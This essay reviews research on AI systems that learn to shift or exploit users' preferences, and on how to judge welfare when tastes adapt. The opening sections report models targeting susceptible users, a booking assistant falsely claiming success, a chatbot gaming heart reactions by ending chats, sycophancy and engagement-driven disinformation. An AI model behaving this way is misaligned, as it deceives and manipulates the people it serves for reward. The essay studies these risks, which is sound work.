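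In a further version, susceptible and other users had identical profiles and opening messages, so the model had to tell them apart during the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of conversations with the others. Its targeting was less precise than before, with many harmful replies going to people who would not reward them.

This harmful behaviour could be hard to detect from the model's average behaviour. Its scores on standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) often barely changed, and when only 2% of users were susceptible, the difference disappeared. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data helped in some settings. In the booking setting, it stopped the assistant from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but the assistant learned to steer people away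 from booking instead.

These results show that a system can learn which users to exploit, but they do not show preference drift. Williams and colleagues call the behaviour "feedback gaming" and reserve "tampering" for deeper and more lasting effects, such as changed preferences. They also trained over as many as ten steps of conversation and found no significant increase in harm compared with one or two steps. They attribute this to unstable training and expect manipulation to become more effective as long-horizon methods improve.

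Meta has since run a comparable experiment on real users. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained versions of a chatbot partly on predictions of whether users would react to a message with a heart. Users do this for about one message in a thousand. The version with the strongest incentive to earn hearts received 28% more of them, but its helpfulness score fell by 16%. The largest gains came in role-play, relationship support and companionship.

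That version also said "bye" in 2.8% of its messages, up from 0.7%, sometimes for no reason. People often leave a heart at the end of a conversation, so training had rewarded the model for ending conversations. This is clear evidence that a model can exploit a quirk in real users' feedback, but the experiment only counted reactions and did not test whether the users themselves changed.

OpenAI ran into a related problem in April 2025, when an update that added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings made its GPT-4o model noticeably sycophantic. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI concluded that this reward had probably contributed, along with other changes. Users in a small trial had seemed to like the new model, but OpenAI began withdrawing it three days after release. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company admitted that it had "focused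 too much on short-term feedback" and promised to give long-term satisfaction heavy weight. Training on long-term satisfaction should help with flattery that people enjoy at first and later regret, but it also increases the reward a system can get by changing what satisfies people.

Competition for an audience may add to the pressure. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained language models to win over simulated social media audiences. Engagement rose by 7.5% and disinformation by 188.6%, even though the models were explicitly told to stay truthful.

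### Do these simulations apply to real platforms?

One objection is that the researchers built the influence into their simulations. Krueger's simulated readers always grow more interested in the topic at the top of the page, and Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulated partisans always hold their views more strongly after seeing content from the other side. A system that learns to use this built-in influence doesn't show that real people can be influenced in the same way.

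The researchers accept much of this criticism. Krueger and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated readers are built to change, and say their point is that a different training method can increase the change. Kasirzadeh and Evans say their simulation shows that exploitation is possible but reveals less about how it would look on a real platform. Its polarising effect is a simplified version of one found in studies of real social media users. Williams and colleagues respond that their results matter as long as a small minority of real users reward harmful replies, which is plausible. Experimenting on real users in these settings would be expensive and ethically difficult.

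These replies show that the concern is reasonable, but not how strong the incentive is in practice, which depends heavily on how easily people's tastes change. If each clip closed 1% of the gap instead of 5%, the viewer at the start of this section would finish about 10 of 20 clips, compared with 11 of 20 documentaries. The system would then get more reward over twenty recommendations by showing her documentaries, though changing her tastes could still bring more reward over a longer period.

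How far ahead real systems optimise also matters. Pinterest engineers reported in *RecoMind* (Ben Ayed, Singh and colleagues, 2025) that large recommenders commonly train on immediate feedback and that reinforcement learning at this scale "remains scarce". Their system optimises over a whole session. In a live test on a video platform, it raised the number of videos people watched for more than ten seconds by 15.81%.

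Some companies now train recommendation systems on outcomes beyond a single session. *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) describes how Kuaishou used reinforcement learning based on the long-term value of the relationship between viewers and creators. The company tested the system on 20% of its live-stream users, more than 20 million people, and later on its short-video feed, where weekly retention rose by 0.021%. Pinterest spent two months testing a system trained on whether people return to content they have saved. Clicks on revisited content rose by about 1%, according to *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025).

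Pinterest has since gone further, and now trains its home feed, related images, search and notifications on rewards based on behaviour that suggests a light user is about to use the site more often. In *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026) looked for such behaviour among people who used the site at most one day a week. About 4% of them moved to three or more days a week, and the strongest early signs of that change included saving images and exploring related ones in depth.

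The company thus chose its training signals partly because they tend to come before a change in people's habits. That change may be good for people, if they have found a useful service, and it may not involve a change in taste. Saves and return visits would rise whether or not people's tastes changed.

Wang and colleagues also explain why Pinterest does not train directly on whether people come back. Return visits are infrequent and delayed, and it is hard to tell which recommendation caused them. This probably gives users some protection, because a system that can't trace a return visit to a recommendation will also struggle to learn which recommendations change people. Training may still reward such changes, even if the system's behavior doesn't fully show it.

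But companies also choose between systems, and that choice can work like the outer selection in Krueger's experiments. Suppose a company tests several versions of a feed for two months and keeps the one with the best retention. Even if each version is myopic, one that happens to make its users easier to retain has an advantage. This selection is much weaker than in population-based training, because a company compares a few versions over months rather than hundreds of learners every few steps. Moving users between versions during the test would reduce the advantage, as context swapping does, but it would also make any version's long-term effects much harder to measure.

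## The view that small biases in advice add up even when the system means well

A recommender may also change people even when its training doesn't reward it for doing so. Suppose a woman asks an AI assistant each week where to eat. It suggests the place she is likely to enjoy most, and she usually goes. Each visit makes her slightly fonder of that place, while she becomes less familiar with the others. Every suggestion is good, but after a few years she may want to go to only one restaurant.

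Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023), in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, argue that this could happen across much of a person's life. They criticise intent alignment, the aim of building AI systems whose actions people would judge to fit their intentions, which they say treats human intentions as free from outside influence. If advice also shapes intentions, a person can approve of every piece of it and still end up with fewer goals open to her. She may not notice the loss. Mitelut and colleagues think evolution gave people a feeling of control as a stand-in for real control, and that feeling could remain after the real control is gone.

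### Agency as a sum of goals

Their definition of agency draws on the economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Philip Pettit, and it looks forward. A person's agency is her ability to select goals that serve her well-being, with the means to achieve them and without domination by others. They write it as a sum:

agency = f(g₁) + f(g₂) + … + f(gₖ)

Here each *g* is a goal, and f(*g*) is what that goal contributes to her agency at the time. To judge an action, an AI system would predict each goal's contribution afterwards, multiply it by a factor *U*, and add up the results. *U* is 1 if the contribution has held steady or grown, and a penalty if it has fallen.

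Suppose a woman has three goals that contribute 5, 3 and 2, so her agency is 10. Some advice would raise the first contribution to 8 and cut the third to 1. A plain sum would rise to 12, which supports giving the advice. If a penalty of −4 replaces the third contribution because it fell, the total is 8 + 3 − 4 = 7. This is below 10, so the system should not give the advice.

Under this formula, though, the system would do better by wiping out a goal than by damaging it. The penalty multiplies whatever is left of the goal, so if the advice destroyed the third goal, the penalty would multiply zero and the total would be 11. Multiplying the penalty by the size of the loss would fix this.

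Mitelut and colleagues allow the penalty to be minus infinity when no loss is acceptable. That seems too strict for most advice, since even learning the violin takes time away from chess. They also offer a version that adds up the goals of everyone the action affects, where a ban on losses would be even stricter.

The researchers want AI systems to calculate agency separately from reward. A commenter on their summary of the paper objected that people value having several good options, so a system that learned human values would learn to protect those options. One of the researchers replied that agency needs priority, because a system that balances it against other aims will keep giving up some of it. He added that human values are flexible, and biology sets no hard limit on how far they can shrink. *Position* (2024), a conference version of the argument, makes the slightly softer claim that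 agency "may need to be separated and explicitly optimized for".

### Four bets with the same average payoff

The simulated person in the experiments chooses among four actions that give rewards with different probabilities but have the same average value. For example, the actions might give rewards of 1, 4, 10 and 100 with probabilities of 100%, 25%, 10% and 1%, so that each is worth 1 on average. The person learns by temporal-difference learning, a standard method that keeps an estimate of each action's value and moves it part of the way towards each new reward. Someone who learns this way can come to prefer one action even though all four are equally good in the long run.

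Some of the learner's estimates will be much noisier than others. The action that always pays 1 soon has an estimate of 1, and it ranks first only when the other three have all had poor luck. Suppose each payoff moves an estimate a tenth of the way toward that payoff. For the action that pays 100, a win then lifts the estimate from near zero to about 10, and about 22 losing tries bring it back below 1. But wins come only once in 100 tries on average, so the estimate is too low most of the time. The estimates for the two middle actions vary enough to take the lead, and those actions pay often enough for this to happen regularly.

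This example suggests where a slight bias might come from, since a system that relied on these estimates would favour some actions over others for no good reason. However, the example has no AI adviser, and the true values never change.

### A nudge 1/200 as large as the noise

In the simulations, the values of the four actions also drift at random. With drift alone, no action has a built-in advantage, although one can lead for thousands of steps by luck. Mitelut and colleagues then added an AI that works out the best action for the person, suggests it, and slightly raises that action's value. This nudge is 1/200 as large as the random changes. The AI has perfect information about the person's values and no aims of its own, so it lacks the incentives to influence people that worry other researchers. Even so, within 10,000 steps the person was choosing one action almost exclusively.

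They also tried freezing the AI's knowledge at the person's initial values, which other researchers have proposed as a remedy for recommenders that polarise their users. The results were similar. An AI with frozen knowledge still pushes the person's values, and nothing makes it change direction.

A rough calculation, separate from their simulations, shows why such a small push can matter. Suppose the random change at each step is equally likely to be anything from −1 to 1, and the AI always adds 0.005 to the same action. After *n* steps the push has added 0.005 × *n*. The random changes partly cancel out, so their typical total (the standard deviation) is only about 0.577 × √*n*. The two are equal after roughly 13,300 steps, which would take more than three and a half years at ten pieces of advice a day.

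| Steps | Total push | Typical random change | Chance that the favoured action is ahead of one rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.5 | 5.8 | 52% |
| 1,000 | 5 | 18.3 | 58% |
| 10,000 | 50 | 57.7 | 73% |
| 100,000 | 500 | 182.6 | 97% |

The last column assumes that the rival starts level and has random changes of its own.

The simulations stopped at 10,000 steps, when the push in this calculation is still slightly smaller than the noise. A 73% chance of beating one rival is also well short of a takeover, so the push can't explain the result by itself. The result probably also depends on the person always picking whichever action is ahead, which turns a slim lead into an exclusive habit. An AI that keeps updating its knowledge can also back an action that is ahead by luck, though the frozen AI can't. Luck alone can produce a long lead in a single run, so the averages over 100 runs are better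 evidence, and in those averages too, most of the reward came from one action.

After a single step, the push on one person is far too small to detect, but a company can average over many users. Independent random changes also cancel out between people, so in the average of about 13,300 users, one step's push is already as large as the typical random error. An assistant that leaned the same way with everyone could shift a population measurably before any user had reason to suspect it. Experiments are needed to find out whether real assistants lean consistently.

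A hard limit on influence would stop the push from growing. Suppose the AI could never add more than 10 units in total to an action's value. It would reach that limit after 2,000 steps, when the typical random change is about 26 units. After 100,000 steps, the favoured action would have about a 52% chance of being ahead of its rival, instead of 97% without the limit. But the developer would have to measure the influence to limit it, and with real people that means separating the change the AI caused from changes with other causes.

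### When choices narrow and tastes do not

In the simulation, the AI's nudge stays the same size however much the person already likes the action. Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, instead studied loops that can reinforce themselves. They call a loop degenerate if the user's interests keep moving away from where they began, without limit.

For example, suppose a user's interest in an item rises by one point whenever she clicks on it and falls by one point whenever she ignores it. If she clicks 60% of the time, her interest rises by an average of 0.2 points per showing. This makes her click more often, and once she clicks 80% of the time, her interest rises by 0.6 points per showing. If she clicks on an item only 40% of the time, her interest falls by an average of 0.2 points per showing, and she clicks on it less and less. The recommender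 didn't create this rule, but it speeds up the change by repeatedly showing her the items she already likes.

Jiang and colleagues propose two remedies, which they tested in a simulation with 100 items. The system can explore, by sometimes showing items other than those it currently ranks highest, or the platform can keep adding new items. Both spread the user's attention more widely. They also describe loops that do not degenerate because interest corrects itself, as when a listener gets tired of a song she has heard too often. It is hard to tell which kind of loop a real platform has, because nobody can observe a user's interest directly.

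Choices can also narrow when tastes don't change. In *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017) simulated 100 users whose utility for each item never changed. On average, users could judge 98% of an item's utility before choosing it, but they favoured items near the top of the list. A user would pick the tenth item over the first only if it looked about 6.3 times as good.

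The researchers compared four common kinds of recommender with random recommendations and with ideal ones based on users' true utilities. They paired each user with the most similar other user and measured their overlap by dividing the number of items both had chosen by the number at least one had chosen. Two people who have each chosen ten items, with five in common, score 5/15, or 0.33. People with similar tastes should overlap somewhat, so the researchers subtracted the score the same pair would get with ideal recommendations.

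When a system trained only once, users became slightly too alike and then returned to the ideal level of similarity. When it retrained at every step, all four kinds of recommender made users more alike than their tastes warranted, and this excess kept growing with no matching gain in utility. Users who got less utility than ideal recommendations would have given them tended to be the ones whose choices had converged most.

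A retrained system makes this mistake because it can't distinguish items a user chose for their quality from items chosen for their position, so it counts the effects of its own ranking as evidence of taste. In a preliminary test, Chaney and colleagues found that reweighting the data could both raise utility and reduce the excess similarity.

This makes shrinking preferences hard to detect in a platform's logs, because the logs could look much the same in either case. Turning off the recommendations might help tell the two apart. Chaney's users would go back to choosing what they had always liked, while users who had acquired a new taste would keep it, at least for a while. The results would be harder to interpret if acquired tastes fade.

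### Tastes that recover and users who resist

Small pushes also add up to much less if changes fade. The table assumes that every change lasts forever. If 0.1% of the accumulated change, whether from the AI or from chance, disappears at each step, the total push levels off at 5 units and the typical random change at about 13. The push then stays smaller than the typical random change, however long the advice continues. For the push to become larger, less than about 0.015% could disappear per step, which means that half of any change would have to survive for more than 4,600 steps. Some tastes may be that durable, but the simulations provide no evidence that they are.

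People can also resist on purpose. In *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025), Mollabagher and Naghizadeh model a user's opinion as a number between −1 and 1. Each recommendation she clicks on moves her opinion towards it. Her original opinion and her friends' opinions also influence her, whether or not she clicks. Whenever she finds she has moved too far from her original opinion, she cuts her probability of clicking by a fixed factor.

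If clicking on everything would take a user past her tolerance, her probability of clicking will eventually fall to zero. The proof assumes that the platform always recommends the same content, that everyone else always clicks, and that her opinion does not affect others. If no friends influence her, her opinion returns to where it started.

A user's complete withdrawal can take a long time. Suppose her opinion starts at 0 and the platform keeps recommending content at 1. When she clicks, her new opinion is 50% her original one, 30% her latest one and 20% the recommendation. If she clicked on everything, her opinion would approach about 0.29. If her tolerance is 0.25, two clicks in a row are enough to exceed it, and she halves her probability of clicking each time that happens. Once she clicks on one recommendation in eight, the expected wait for two clicks in a row is about 72 steps. At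 one in 64, it is about 4,160 steps. The rule also never raises her probability of clicking, even after her opinion has fully recovered, so her complete withdrawal is partly a product of the rule.

If she withdraws, she misses content she would have enjoyed. If every item she clicks on is worth 1 to her, withdrawing is better for her in the long run here only if she puts more than 3.5 times as much weight on keeping her opinion as on the content. Withdrawing also doesn't fully protect her opinion. Suppose we replace her own latest opinion in the formula with that of friends who started with the same opinion and click on everything. They end up at about 0.29, and she ends up at about 0.11 without clicking on anything. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh include this indirect influence because people still hear from their friends after they stop following recommendations.

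The user in this model also has the advantage of knowing exactly what she used to think, which real people often lack. Someone facing the 0.005 push would find it much harder to react in time. After 1,000 steps, the favoured action has only a 58% chance of being ahead of its rival, and even if it is ahead, she could reasonably put that down to chance.

### Fewer choices and more reward

A narrower life is also not necessarily a worse one. People who marry or settle on a career give up other possibilities, often gladly. Lankireddy and colleagues discuss a study by Nguyen and colleagues (2014), which found that a film recommender showed its users a narrowing set of films over time, but that users who followed its recommendations had a positive experience. In simulations by Mitelut and colleagues, the person's average total reward was much higher with the AI than without it.

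They would reply that this is the danger, because reward can rise while agency falls. But their simulations track which actions the person chooses, while they define agency by which goals she can still achieve. A diner who always orders the same dish can still order the others. The argument is stronger when people lose the options they don't use, as when someone forgets a language she has stopped speaking or loses touch with a friend she has stopped calling.

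Losing those options makes a person more vulnerable even if her life is going well. Suppose one person has a single option worth 10, and another has four options worth 6 each but can use only one at a time. If each option has an independent 30% chance of disappearing, the first person can expect 7 and the second about 5.95. But the first person has a 30% chance of being left with nothing, compared with less than 1% for the second. Someone who worries about the worst case would therefore prefer the four options, even though their expected value is lower.

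It is also unclear how much of the extra reward in the simulation is a real gain, since the AI raises the value of the action it suggests and the model uses one number for two different kinds of change. The increase could represent a cook improving a dish because a regular customer likes it, which leaves the customer better off. It could also represent a change in her tastes, in which case the extra reward is open to the same doubt as the clip viewer's higher score.

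## The view that welfare can still be measured when tastes adapt

Economists usually judge an economy by how well it satisfies people's preferences, so they have the same problem when the economy itself helps to shape those preferences. They call such preferences endogenous. Von Weizsäcker took up the problem in *Notes on endogenous change of tastes* (1971). His British Academy lecture *Democracy, the Market, and Human Behaviour* (2012) compares it to measuring tables with a rod whose length depends on the table. *Freedom, Wealth and Adaptive Preferences* (2013) adds that such a rod might still be useful to someone who knew how its length changed.

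His proposal is that tastes change in a particular direction: people come to favour whatever they currently have. His example is someone who lives in Berlin but would prefer Paris. If her tastes are adaptive, she will still prefer Paris once she has moved there and got used to it. A contented Berliner may also come to prefer Paris after living there, although she would have refused to move. (Elster uses the term "adaptive preferences" for something closely related, but draws a more worrying conclusion.)

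The 1971 result covered only two goods, and many theorists believed it would not hold for more. In *The Welfare Economics of Adaptive Preferences* (2005), von Weizsäcker proved a version for any number of goods.

### Comparing bundles without comparing tastes

The 2005 model describes a consumer with two lists of numbers. One list, *x*, is the bundle of goods she currently consumes, and the other, *q*, describes her tastes. Her tastes change at the rate

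dq/dt = Qx − αq

where Q converts consumption into tastes and α is the speed at which the influence of past consumption fades. If she keeps consuming the same bundle, her tastes settle at Qx/α. She is then fully used to that bundle.

Becker and Murphy's stock of past consumption follows the same kind of rule, but they put the stock into one fixed utility function, which lets them add up a person's utility over her life. Von Weizsäcker writes utility as U(x; q) and treats each *q* as a different set of preferences. On his view, utilities under different tastes are not comparable, so the total of 13.6 for the viewer who watched twenty clips is not valid, because it adds utilities from twenty different sets of tastes.

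He can still compare two bundles under the same tastes. A consumer's utility number may rise because she consumes something different or because her tastes have changed, and he keeps only the first part:

Û = the sum, over all goods *i*, of (∂U/∂xᵢ) × (dxᵢ/dt)

When Û is positive, her real income is rising, as judged by her current tastes. He calls a moment an improvement point if, by her tastes at that moment, her bundle is at least as good as the ones she had just before. An improvement path consists of such moments and ends with a definite gain.

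The test compares purchases only with earlier ones, which matters when tastes drift. Suppose a listener with a fixed budget spends a little more on jazz each month as she grows to like it. By her present tastes, this month's purchases are better than both last month's and next month's, so a forward comparison would count the same gradual change as a decline. Von Weizsäcker thinks it reasonable to count such changes as improvements, because the listener could have kept buying what she bought before.

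Only one assumption, his Improvement Axiom, connects different sets of tastes. Under this axiom, a person who is already used to her bundle would choose an improvement path over staying put, even though she knows her tastes will change along the way. She doesn't have to know how they will change.

### A ranking that does not depend on current tastes

The main theorem has five conditions, given here without their technical details:

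- Whatever her tastes and the prices, the consumer has a single best bundle that she can afford.
- She always prefers more of every good.
- If prices and her budget stay fixed, her consumption settles on one bundle, whatever tastes she started with.
- A tiny change in the bundles or in her tastes never reverses a strict preference.
- No improvement path that starts from a bundle she is used to ever returns to that bundle.

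If all five hold, there is a function V(x) that ranks every bundle in the relevant range. V(y) is greater than V(x) exactly when an improvement path leads from x to y for a consumer whose tastes start out adapted to x. Von Weizsäcker calls V a "quasi-utility function" because it works like a utility function but stays the same when her tastes change. It matches her long-run demand, meaning what she buys at given prices once her tastes have settled. In principle, an economist could therefore estimate V from purchases.

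The proof depends on the jazz listener's kind of drift, in which changes she makes within a fixed budget never count as making her worse off. If her long-run choices were inconsistent, so that she chose B over A, C over B and then A over C, the corresponding improvement paths would form a loop. The fifth condition forbids loops, so her long-run choices must be consistent, and a utility function can represent consistent choices.

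### Moves that last and moves that go in circles

Whether the fifth condition holds depends on how tastes respond to change. Suppose feed A is mostly documentaries and feed B is mostly clips. The numbers below are invented. Each row uses one set of tastes, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

| Kind of tastes | Feed she is used to | Utility of A | Utility of B | If she can switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
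| Adaptive | A | 5 | 6 | Moves to B |
| Adaptive | B | 4 | 8 | Stays with B |
| Novelty-seeking | A | 5 | 6 | Moves to B |
| Novelty-seeking | B | 6 | 5 | Moves back to A |

With adaptive tastes, the viewer prefers feed B before she switches to it and prefers it more strongly afterwards. With novelty-seeking tastes, which von Weizsäcker calls anti-adaptive, she prefers whichever feed she is not used to. After twelve switches, each an improvement by her tastes at the time, she is back with the documentaries. No function V could rank the two feeds in this case, because it would have to place B both above and below A.

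Von Weizsäcker's own example is a man who sells his piano for €500, finds that he now values a piano at more than €700, and buys a similar one for €700. He has lost €200, and someone else has gained it. If he is then given €200, he is back where he started, although he welcomed every step. Von Weizsäcker expects tastes that change in this way to be rare, partly because people learn from such losses and partly because evolution would have weeded out people so easy to exploit.

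Someone who wants fish after several days of meat may have an ordinary liking for variety rather than changed tastes. Von Weizsäcker accounts for this by measuring consumption over periods long enough to include the whole cycle.

### Ranking two states that each look best from within

The contented Berliner is a harder case, because she prefers Berlin while she lives there but would prefer Paris if she lived in Paris. Von Weizsäcker asks whether a series of smaller steps, each of which she would welcome, leads from living in one city to living in the other, and whether any such series leads back.

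A version of his two-good example shows how this can work. Suppose a woman's utility from *y*₁ hours of music and *y*₂ hours of film a month is −(*w*/*y*₁ + 1/*y*₂), where *w* is the ratio of music to film that she is used to. If she is used to *x*₁ hours of music and *x*₂ hours of film, *w* is *x*₁/*x*₂, and she prefers the new mix whenever

*x*₁/*y*₁ + *x*₂/*y*₂ < 2

Let A be 2 hours of music and 16 of film, and let B be 8 hours of music and 9 of film.

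| Mix she is used to | Mix on offer | Sum | Does she accept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (2 music, 16 film) | B (8 music, 9 film) | 2.03 | No |
| B | A | 4.56 | No |
| A | Halfway mix (4 music, 12 film) | 1.83 | Yes |
| Halfway mix | B | 1.83 | Yes |

She would refuse to jump directly between A and B in either direction, but she would go from A to B in two steps if her tastes had time to adapt in between. If two positive numbers add up to less than 2, their product is less than 1, so every change she accepts raises the product of her music hours and film hours. That product is 32 at A, 48 at the halfway mix and 72 at B, so no series of steps she would accept leads from B back to A. The product therefore serves as V in this example and ranks B above A.

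### When adaptive tastes are enough

The 2005 theorem assumes that improvement paths never go in circles. In the 2013 draft, von Weizsäcker tries to derive this from the Berlin and Paris definition. He proves that adaptive tastes rule out circles under certain conditions. He also proves the converse, that tastes are adaptive if there are no circles, for cases where long-run demand does not depend on starting tastes. The abstract of *Adaptive Preferences and Institutional Stability* (2014) states the combined result as "if and only if". His book *Freedom and Adaptive Preferences* (2024) develops the theory at length and applies it to imitation and advertising.

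The theorem does not hold without its conditions, as a counterexample in the 2013 draft shows. Someone used to A ranks B first, then A, then C. Once she is used to B, she ranks C first, then B, then A. Once she is used to C, she ranks A first, then C, then B. Her tastes are adaptive, since after each move she still prefers her new option to the one she left, yet she goes from A to B to C and back to A. Von Weizsäcker excludes such cases by assuming that quantities vary continuously and that different tastes are related in a regular way. He also warned in 2005 that his theorem does not simply carry over to goods that come only in whole units. Choosing among a few separate apps may resemble the counterexample more than the cases the theorem covers.

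As evidence that real tastes are adaptive, von Weizsäcker cites experiments in which researchers give mugs to half of a group at random, and the owners then value the mugs more than the others do. This fits his hypothesis, but it concerns owning an object rather than months of gradual change. He also cites habit formation, repeat purchases and the costs of switching between products, and he does not think it matters much for his purposes which of these causes is at work. But the cause is very important when judging a recommender, because his method would count someone as preferring a service even if they stayed only because leaving is a nuisance.

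### Applying the test to a recommender

Von Weizsäcker's model is about consumers facing prices, so applying it to a feed is an extrapolation. The natural test is whether a user would accept each change in her feed, given the tastes she has when it happens. The weekly restaurant suggestion passes because it is always the place the woman would enjoy most. Mitelut and colleagues would object that she is losing other goals she could have pursued, but V ranks only what she consumes. The long-horizon system that showed a viewer only clips fails because its first few recommendations were changes for the worse by the viewer's tastes at the time, at least if finishing a video is a sign of preferring it.

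A change does not pass this test just because people approve of it afterwards. Suppose a streaming service moved the woman in the music and film example straight from B to A. V would fall from 72 to 32, and no improvement path leads from B to A. Yet once she was used to A, she would prefer it to B and could sincerely say so in a survey. With adaptive tastes, people who accept a change beforehand will also approve of it later, but approval in a survey three months after a redesign does not show that users would have accepted it beforehand. Asking them before the change is better, though a click is poor evidence of acceptance if it comes from impulse or a mistaken belief.

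Some feeds may also violate the theorem's third condition. Suppose the clip viewer chooses her own videos and always picks the kind with the higher weight. If she starts with a weight of 0.51 on clips, she ends up watching only clips, but if she starts at 0.49, she ends up watching only documentaries. Her long-run choice depends on where she began, so the theorem does not apply. Von Weizsäcker recognises this kind of case in the 2013 draft, and thinks the consumer is likely to settle on an option that is better than the nearby alternatives but not the best available.

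A feed would cause more serious trouble if it left people wanting whatever they were not currently getting. They would welcome each change but end up no better off. The platform would record a successful recommendation every time, much as the trader gains each time the man sells his piano and buys another. Von Weizsäcker's reasons for expecting such tastes to disappear are also weaker here, because a few wasted minutes are harder to notice than a loss of €200. A company could look for this pattern by comparing what a user watches over periods long enough to allow for ordinary variety. If her monthly viewing keeps returning to the same mix, her clicks along the way are not evidence that the feed has improved.

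### Vanberg's criticism and the slide into dependence

Even if all the conditions hold, V may not measure how well someone's life is going. The economist Christoph Vanberg raises several doubts in *Adaptive Preferences, Normative Individualism, and Individual Liberty* (2014). One is that the Improvement Axiom concerns sequences of bundles, while V ranks the bundles themselves. The woman at A may prefer a gradual journey to B over staying put, but it doesn't follow that B is better than A, and at the outset she would deny that it is. Von Weizsäcker must also assume that the end of a welcome journey is better than its beginning.

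Vanberg also worries that the ranking could justify coercion. If B is better for a person, a government could move her there directly, as a parent might force a child to learn the piano. Von Weizsäcker wants to protect people's freedom to choose, and defends choices as legitimate because they are the person's own. Vanberg replies that if choices matter for this reason, economists do not need a single correct ranking, and it makes no difference whether tastes are adaptive.

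Von Weizsäcker could avoid the coercion problem by approving only changes that people accept at each step. V would then only guarantee that a series of accepted changes does not go in a circle. This would still help someone judge a feed, but it would not justify a platform in overriding its users when V ranks another feed higher.

Vanberg's remaining objection is that people can also acquire bad habits through steps they welcome. His examples are alcohol and tobacco, where tastes seem to adapt but the Improvement Axiom is much less plausible.

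Suppose we could compare a smoker's enjoyment of life over time, which von Weizsäcker does not allow. She starts at 10. Each additional daily cigarette raises her enjoyment by 1 when she takes it up, but getting used to it lowers her enjoyment by 2, and giving it up would at first lower it by another 3. After five such steps, she smokes five cigarettes a day and her enjoyment has fallen to 5. She welcomed every increase and, with her current tastes, would refuse to cut down, so the series counts as an improvement path. A recommendation service that added a few welcome minutes to someone's evening use each month could have the same effect.

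The theory does not capture the smoker's loss because it leaves out the effect of changing tastes on how much she enjoys her life. The simplest proof in the 2013 draft assumes that people get the most from a bundle once they are used to it. If that were true of enjoyment, each accepted step would raise it and adaptation would never lower it, so nobody could end up back at the start. The smoker is a counterexample to this assumption. Unlike the smoker in Becker and Murphy's theory, she considers only her present utility. If she could foresee the whole path, she might well refuse the first cigarette, but then the Improvement Axiom would be false of her.

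### Preferences that people choose

*A Theory of Chosen Preferences* (Bernheim, Braghieri and colleagues, 2021) gives people a more active part in changing their tastes than von Weizsäcker's model, in which tastes follow consumption automatically. In the 2021 model, people adopt worldviews that shape how they judge their experiences. A trait called mindset flexibility determines how much weight someone gives to the worldview she expects to have, relative to her current one.

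For example, suppose a man is considering joining a running club. He now values a runner's life at 3 and his current life at 5, but he expects to value a runner's life at 8 if he becomes a runner. If he gives his future valuation a quarter of the weight, joining is worth 0.75 × 3 + 0.25 × 8 = 4.25, so he doesn't join. If he gives it three quarters of the weight, joining is worth 6.75, so he joins.

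Von Weizsäcker's consumer would refuse this jump, and could become a runner only through smaller steps that each appealed to her at the time. The chosen-preferences approach can explain why someone would knowingly take up a life that does not yet appeal to him. But it does so by comparing the values of two outlooks on one scale, which von Weizsäcker set out to avoid. Flexibility may also make a person easier for a recommender to change, because he already gives weight to the tastes it would instill in him.

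## The view that adapted preferences are a poor guide to well-being

People who come to favour what they have may also stop wanting what they can't get. Elster's example is the fable of a hungry fox who can't reach some grapes, decides that they are sour and loses interest. If welfare consists of satisfied wants, keeping the grapes from him does him no harm. But in *Sour grapes* (2016), a chapter of his book of the same name, first published in 1983, Elster points out that the fox thinks the grapes are sour only because he expects to go without them, so his indifference can't justify withholding them. The preface to a later edition of the book notes that if people could adapt to anything, anything we did would satisfy their preferences.

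### How the want arose

Suppose a woman's feed used to mix opera, local news and cooking videos. Two years later it shows her almost nothing but cooking, and she says she is content. Elster's essay *Sour grapes* distinguishes adaptation from other processes that could produce the same contentment.

She may have learned something. If she tried all three and found that she likes cooking best, her new preference is better informed than her old one, and Elster thinks it should count for more. Restoring the old feed would help to show whether this happened. A preference based on learning usually survives a return to the old situation, while one based on habit or resignation tends to reverse. (Addictions can survive too, so a lasting preference doesn't prove that she learned anything.)

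Or she may have decided to become a better cook and trained the feed to help her. Elster calls this character planning and thinks it can make people better off without reducing their autonomy. He also sees no problem if she blocked the opera herself because it kept her up at night, since her preference then caused the narrow feed and not the other way round. But he condemns outright the deliberate manipulation of her wants by someone else.

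In one form of adaptation, a person's preferences change without anyone intending it or the person noticing, and the change relieves the frustration of wanting something out of reach. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* describes this as only one of several forms. For example, a woman may never feel frustrated by the loss of opera from her recommendations, because it may disappear too gradually for her to miss it.

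A recommender trained to raise long-run engagement doesn't fit neatly into these categories. Elster argues that rulers benefit when their subjects become content with little, but that the subjects adapt because frustration is painful, not because adapting benefits the rulers. With this kind of recommender, higher engagement can be part of the explanation for why users change, because training can reward the system for changing them. The result resembles manipulation even if nobody planned it.

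Because it is hard to observe how a want formed, Elster offers two indirect tests. The first is whether the person is free to do otherwise and knows it. If a woman who prefers cooking to opera knows that she can watch opera whenever she likes, necessity did not shape her preference, although habit might have. The second is whether losing an option has reversed the person's ranking of any two things. If the fox preferred raspberries to strawberries before giving up on the grapes, he should still do so afterward. In another example, a free man would rather be a prisoner in a concentration camp than a guard, but once he is inside he would rather be a guard than either a prisoner or a free man. Learning can also reverse a ranking, so a reversal is suspicious only if learning doesn't explain it.

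Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, argues that Elster never makes clear why character planning is acceptable and adaptation isn't. The difference can't be only that adaptation is unconscious, since people rarely make a conscious effort to want food or sleep. Colburn's answer is that adaptation involves covert influence, meaning that what actually explains the preference would no longer explain it if the person knew about it. For example, a cinema flashes single-frame adverts for ice cream during a film, and some of the audience come out wanting ice cream. They think they want it because it is nice. If they learned about the adverts, they would have to find a reason of their own or disown the desire.

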